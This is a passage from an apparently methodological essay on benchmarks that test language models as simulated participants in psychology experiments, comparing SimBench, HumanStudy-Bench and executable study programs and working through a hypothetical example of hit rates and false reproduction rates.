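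Cummins split the participants, which tests whether the settings work for new people answering the same questions. A benchmark meant to support new studies should split the studies instead. Researchers could tune the prompts on one set of robust and failed effects, then keep the prompts unchanged and report results only for effects outside that set.

The plan should state the exact model version, the prompts and personas, the temperature, the number of runs, the statistical tests and the equivalence range. It also needs rules for refusals and for answers that never vary, which left Park and colleagues unable to use six of their 14 *Many Labs 2* studies. Researchers who compare several configurations should list them beforehand and report the results for all of them. They should also set the equivalence range before seeing the predictions. In Shao and colleagues' analysis, a model with no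 real response would pass about 1.6 tests that a prediction of zero would fail. If researchers could choose a separate range for each effect after seeing the predictions, that number would rise to about 49.

### How existing benchmarks choose and score human results

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 data sets of human answers to surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other tasks. They measured how much closer a model's predicted distribution of answers came to the human one than an equal split across the options did:

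score = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people / average distance from equal split to people)

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. It is now an old model, so the score says little about current ones.

SimBench does not test experimental effects. Hu and colleagues considered the Many Labs data but left them out because the experimental conditions were too complex for the benchmark's format, so SimBench contains neither the robust effects nor the failed ones from those projects. Chat models taking the benchmark estimate the percentage of a group that would choose each option. They scored much worse, often below zero, when Hu and colleagues instead used the probabilities the models gave to each answer. The top scores therefore measure how well models forecast a group's answers, not how well they answer as participants.

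SimBench sets minimum group sizes but does not weight its scores by the precision of the human data. The minimum is 300 people for many data sets but only 10 for two. Suppose 75% of a population would say yes to a question, and human answers are on average 0.25 from an equal split. A model that predicted exactly 75% would score about 92 on average against samples of 300 people, but about 55 against samples of 10.

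Hu and colleagues argue that leakage is unlikely to matter much, because most of the data are in specialised file formats and the models' scores are far from perfect. Both points are reasonable, but published reports often contain survey results in ordinary text, and a model that has learned some of those results can still score well below 100.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests experimental effects directly by rebuilding 12 classic studies, including experiments on framing, anchoring and trust. The newer version by Liu and colleagues, which supplied the probability score described earlier, keeps only hypotheses that later human research supports. This selects robust effects well but leaves out failed ones, so a model that always showed a strong effect in the predicted direction would score highly.

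The numerical targets still come from the original studies. In one of them, people offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, with an effect of 1.58. The later estimates that Liu and colleagues cite range from about 0.4 to 1.1. A model that produced an effect of 0.4 would match some of the later evidence but fall far short of the target. Across the benchmark, 54% of the simulated effects in the right direction were less than half or more than twice the published size, and overestimates were more common than underestimates.

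HumanStudy-Bench allows for human uncertainty in its probability score but gives precise and imprecise studies equal weight in the average. In their paper on the first version, Liu and colleagues argue that with unequal weights, a single large study could dominate the average and researchers could raise a score by simulating more participants. Capping the weights would solve the first problem, and basing them only on the human standard errors would solve the second.

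The scoring also assumes that a model has not learned from the human responses in a study. That may be true of individual answers, but the model is scored against summary results that textbooks have repeated for decades. Neither version tests whether a model is recalling those results or simulating the participants.

The two versions also show that conclusions can depend on how a benchmark is built. Picking one of the ten models at random for each answer gave one of the lowest scores in the first version, but in the second, a mixture of ten models did at least as well as most single models. Between versions, the researchers replaced one study and one model, and changed which hypotheses counted and how they averaged the scores. The old averaging formula could hide failures. It gave 0.95 for scores of 0.999 and 0.30 on two tests, whose ordinary average is 0.65. The published results do not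 show which change reversed the finding.

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, rather than a benchmark, for turning a published study into a program. The program presents material and questions to simulated participants and records the model, the full prompt and the raw answer each time. The tool also flags missing or contradictory details in the paper. When 12 researchers tried it on studies they knew well, it flagged 98 such issues, between 4 and 15 per study. In an anchoring study, it could not read some of the anchors from a scanned table, so it prompted the user to supply them instead of inventing plausible numbers.

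These records would make it much easier to check whether researchers followed their plan, and users could change a study's content while keeping its procedure. But the tool also makes it easy to try many configurations, so it is more important to choose them in advance. Liu and colleagues say that claims about people still require human evidence.

| | SimBench | HumanStudy-Bench | Executable study programs |
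|---|---|---|---|
| Human results | answers from 20 data sets | effects from 12 classic studies | any study the user supplies |
| Weights by human uncertainty | no | only within the probability score | no overall score |
| Includes failed replications | no | no | only if the user adds them |
| Controls for leakage | no direct test | no | no, but the user can change the content |

### An example with 20 robust and 20 failed effects

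Suppose researchers follow the whole procedure with 20 robust and 20 failed effects, each from a different study. The model reproduces 15 of the robust effects and 7 of the failed ones.

| | Reproduced | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust effects (hit rate) | 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| Failed effects (false reproduction rate) | 7 of 20 | 35% | 15% to 59% |

The model matches the original papers on 22 of the 40 effects and the replications on 28. Neither total shows where its errors are, so researchers should report the two rates separately. They should also count significant effects in the opposite direction to the original claim, which are errors that the false reproduction rate omits.

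The 40-point gap between the rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .025), which is reasonable evidence that the model distinguishes real effects from false ones. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 62 points. If half of the findings in some field are real, the best estimate is that 68% of the effects this model reproduces would be real. That share would be 46% if both rates were at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, which is worse than choosing findings at random, and 86% if both were at the favourable ends. Even a model that reproduced none of the 20 failed effects could have a false reproduction rate as high as 17%.

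Comparing models is harder still. Suppose a second model reproduces 12 of the 20 robust effects, and its results differ from the first model's on seven effects. The first model reproduces five of those seven, and the second reproduces the other two. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time.

To estimate a false reproduction rate of about 35% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need nearly 90 failed effects. *Many Labs 2* supplies 13, Holzmeister and colleagues' online experiments supply 12, and about half of the 98 SCORE papers that teams retested with new data failed to replicate. Together these would nearly reach that number, but many would have to be excluded because they need pictures or physical tasks, or because their replications were too small to rule out a modest effect.

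### Do robust effects make the test too easy?

A critic could object that a list of robust effects will consist mostly of large, famous ones. Models' training data is likely to include descriptions of these effects, and most effects that researchers want to predict are smaller and less obvious. A high hit rate on anchoring and framing would then be weak evidence that a model can predict the results of a new study.

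The objection is partly right, because selecting effects by statistical significance favours large ones. In a replication with 500 people per group, a true effect of d = 0.3 will almost certainly be significant, but an effect of 0.1 will be significant only about 35% of the time. The mix of test items can also change which models look best. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, raised SimBench scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered them where people were most divided. A benchmark of large, reliable effects could similarly favour one kind of model.

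The best approach is to select effects by how precisely researchers have measured them, whatever the result. For example, a benchmark could include every suitable effect whose replication had a standard error below 0.03, which requires a little over 2,200 people per group. Small effects would then qualify as easily as large ones. *Many Labs 2* already supplies some small effects, such as the 0.12 effect of consumer wording and the 0.18 effect of being unprepared in class. The benchmark should report hit rates separately for small and large effects, so that success on large effects such as anchoring does not obscure failure on subtler manipulations.

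Choosing precisely estimated effects still favors famous findings, because large teams tend to replicate well-known studies. Adding matched effects that failed to replicate and using new wordings make recall less useful, but only new experiments can show how a model performs on questions that psychologists have not already studied. The benchmark should include those experiments whether or not they find an effect. They are expensive because each needs thousands of participants, but many research teams could test their models on the same results until those results enter the training data.
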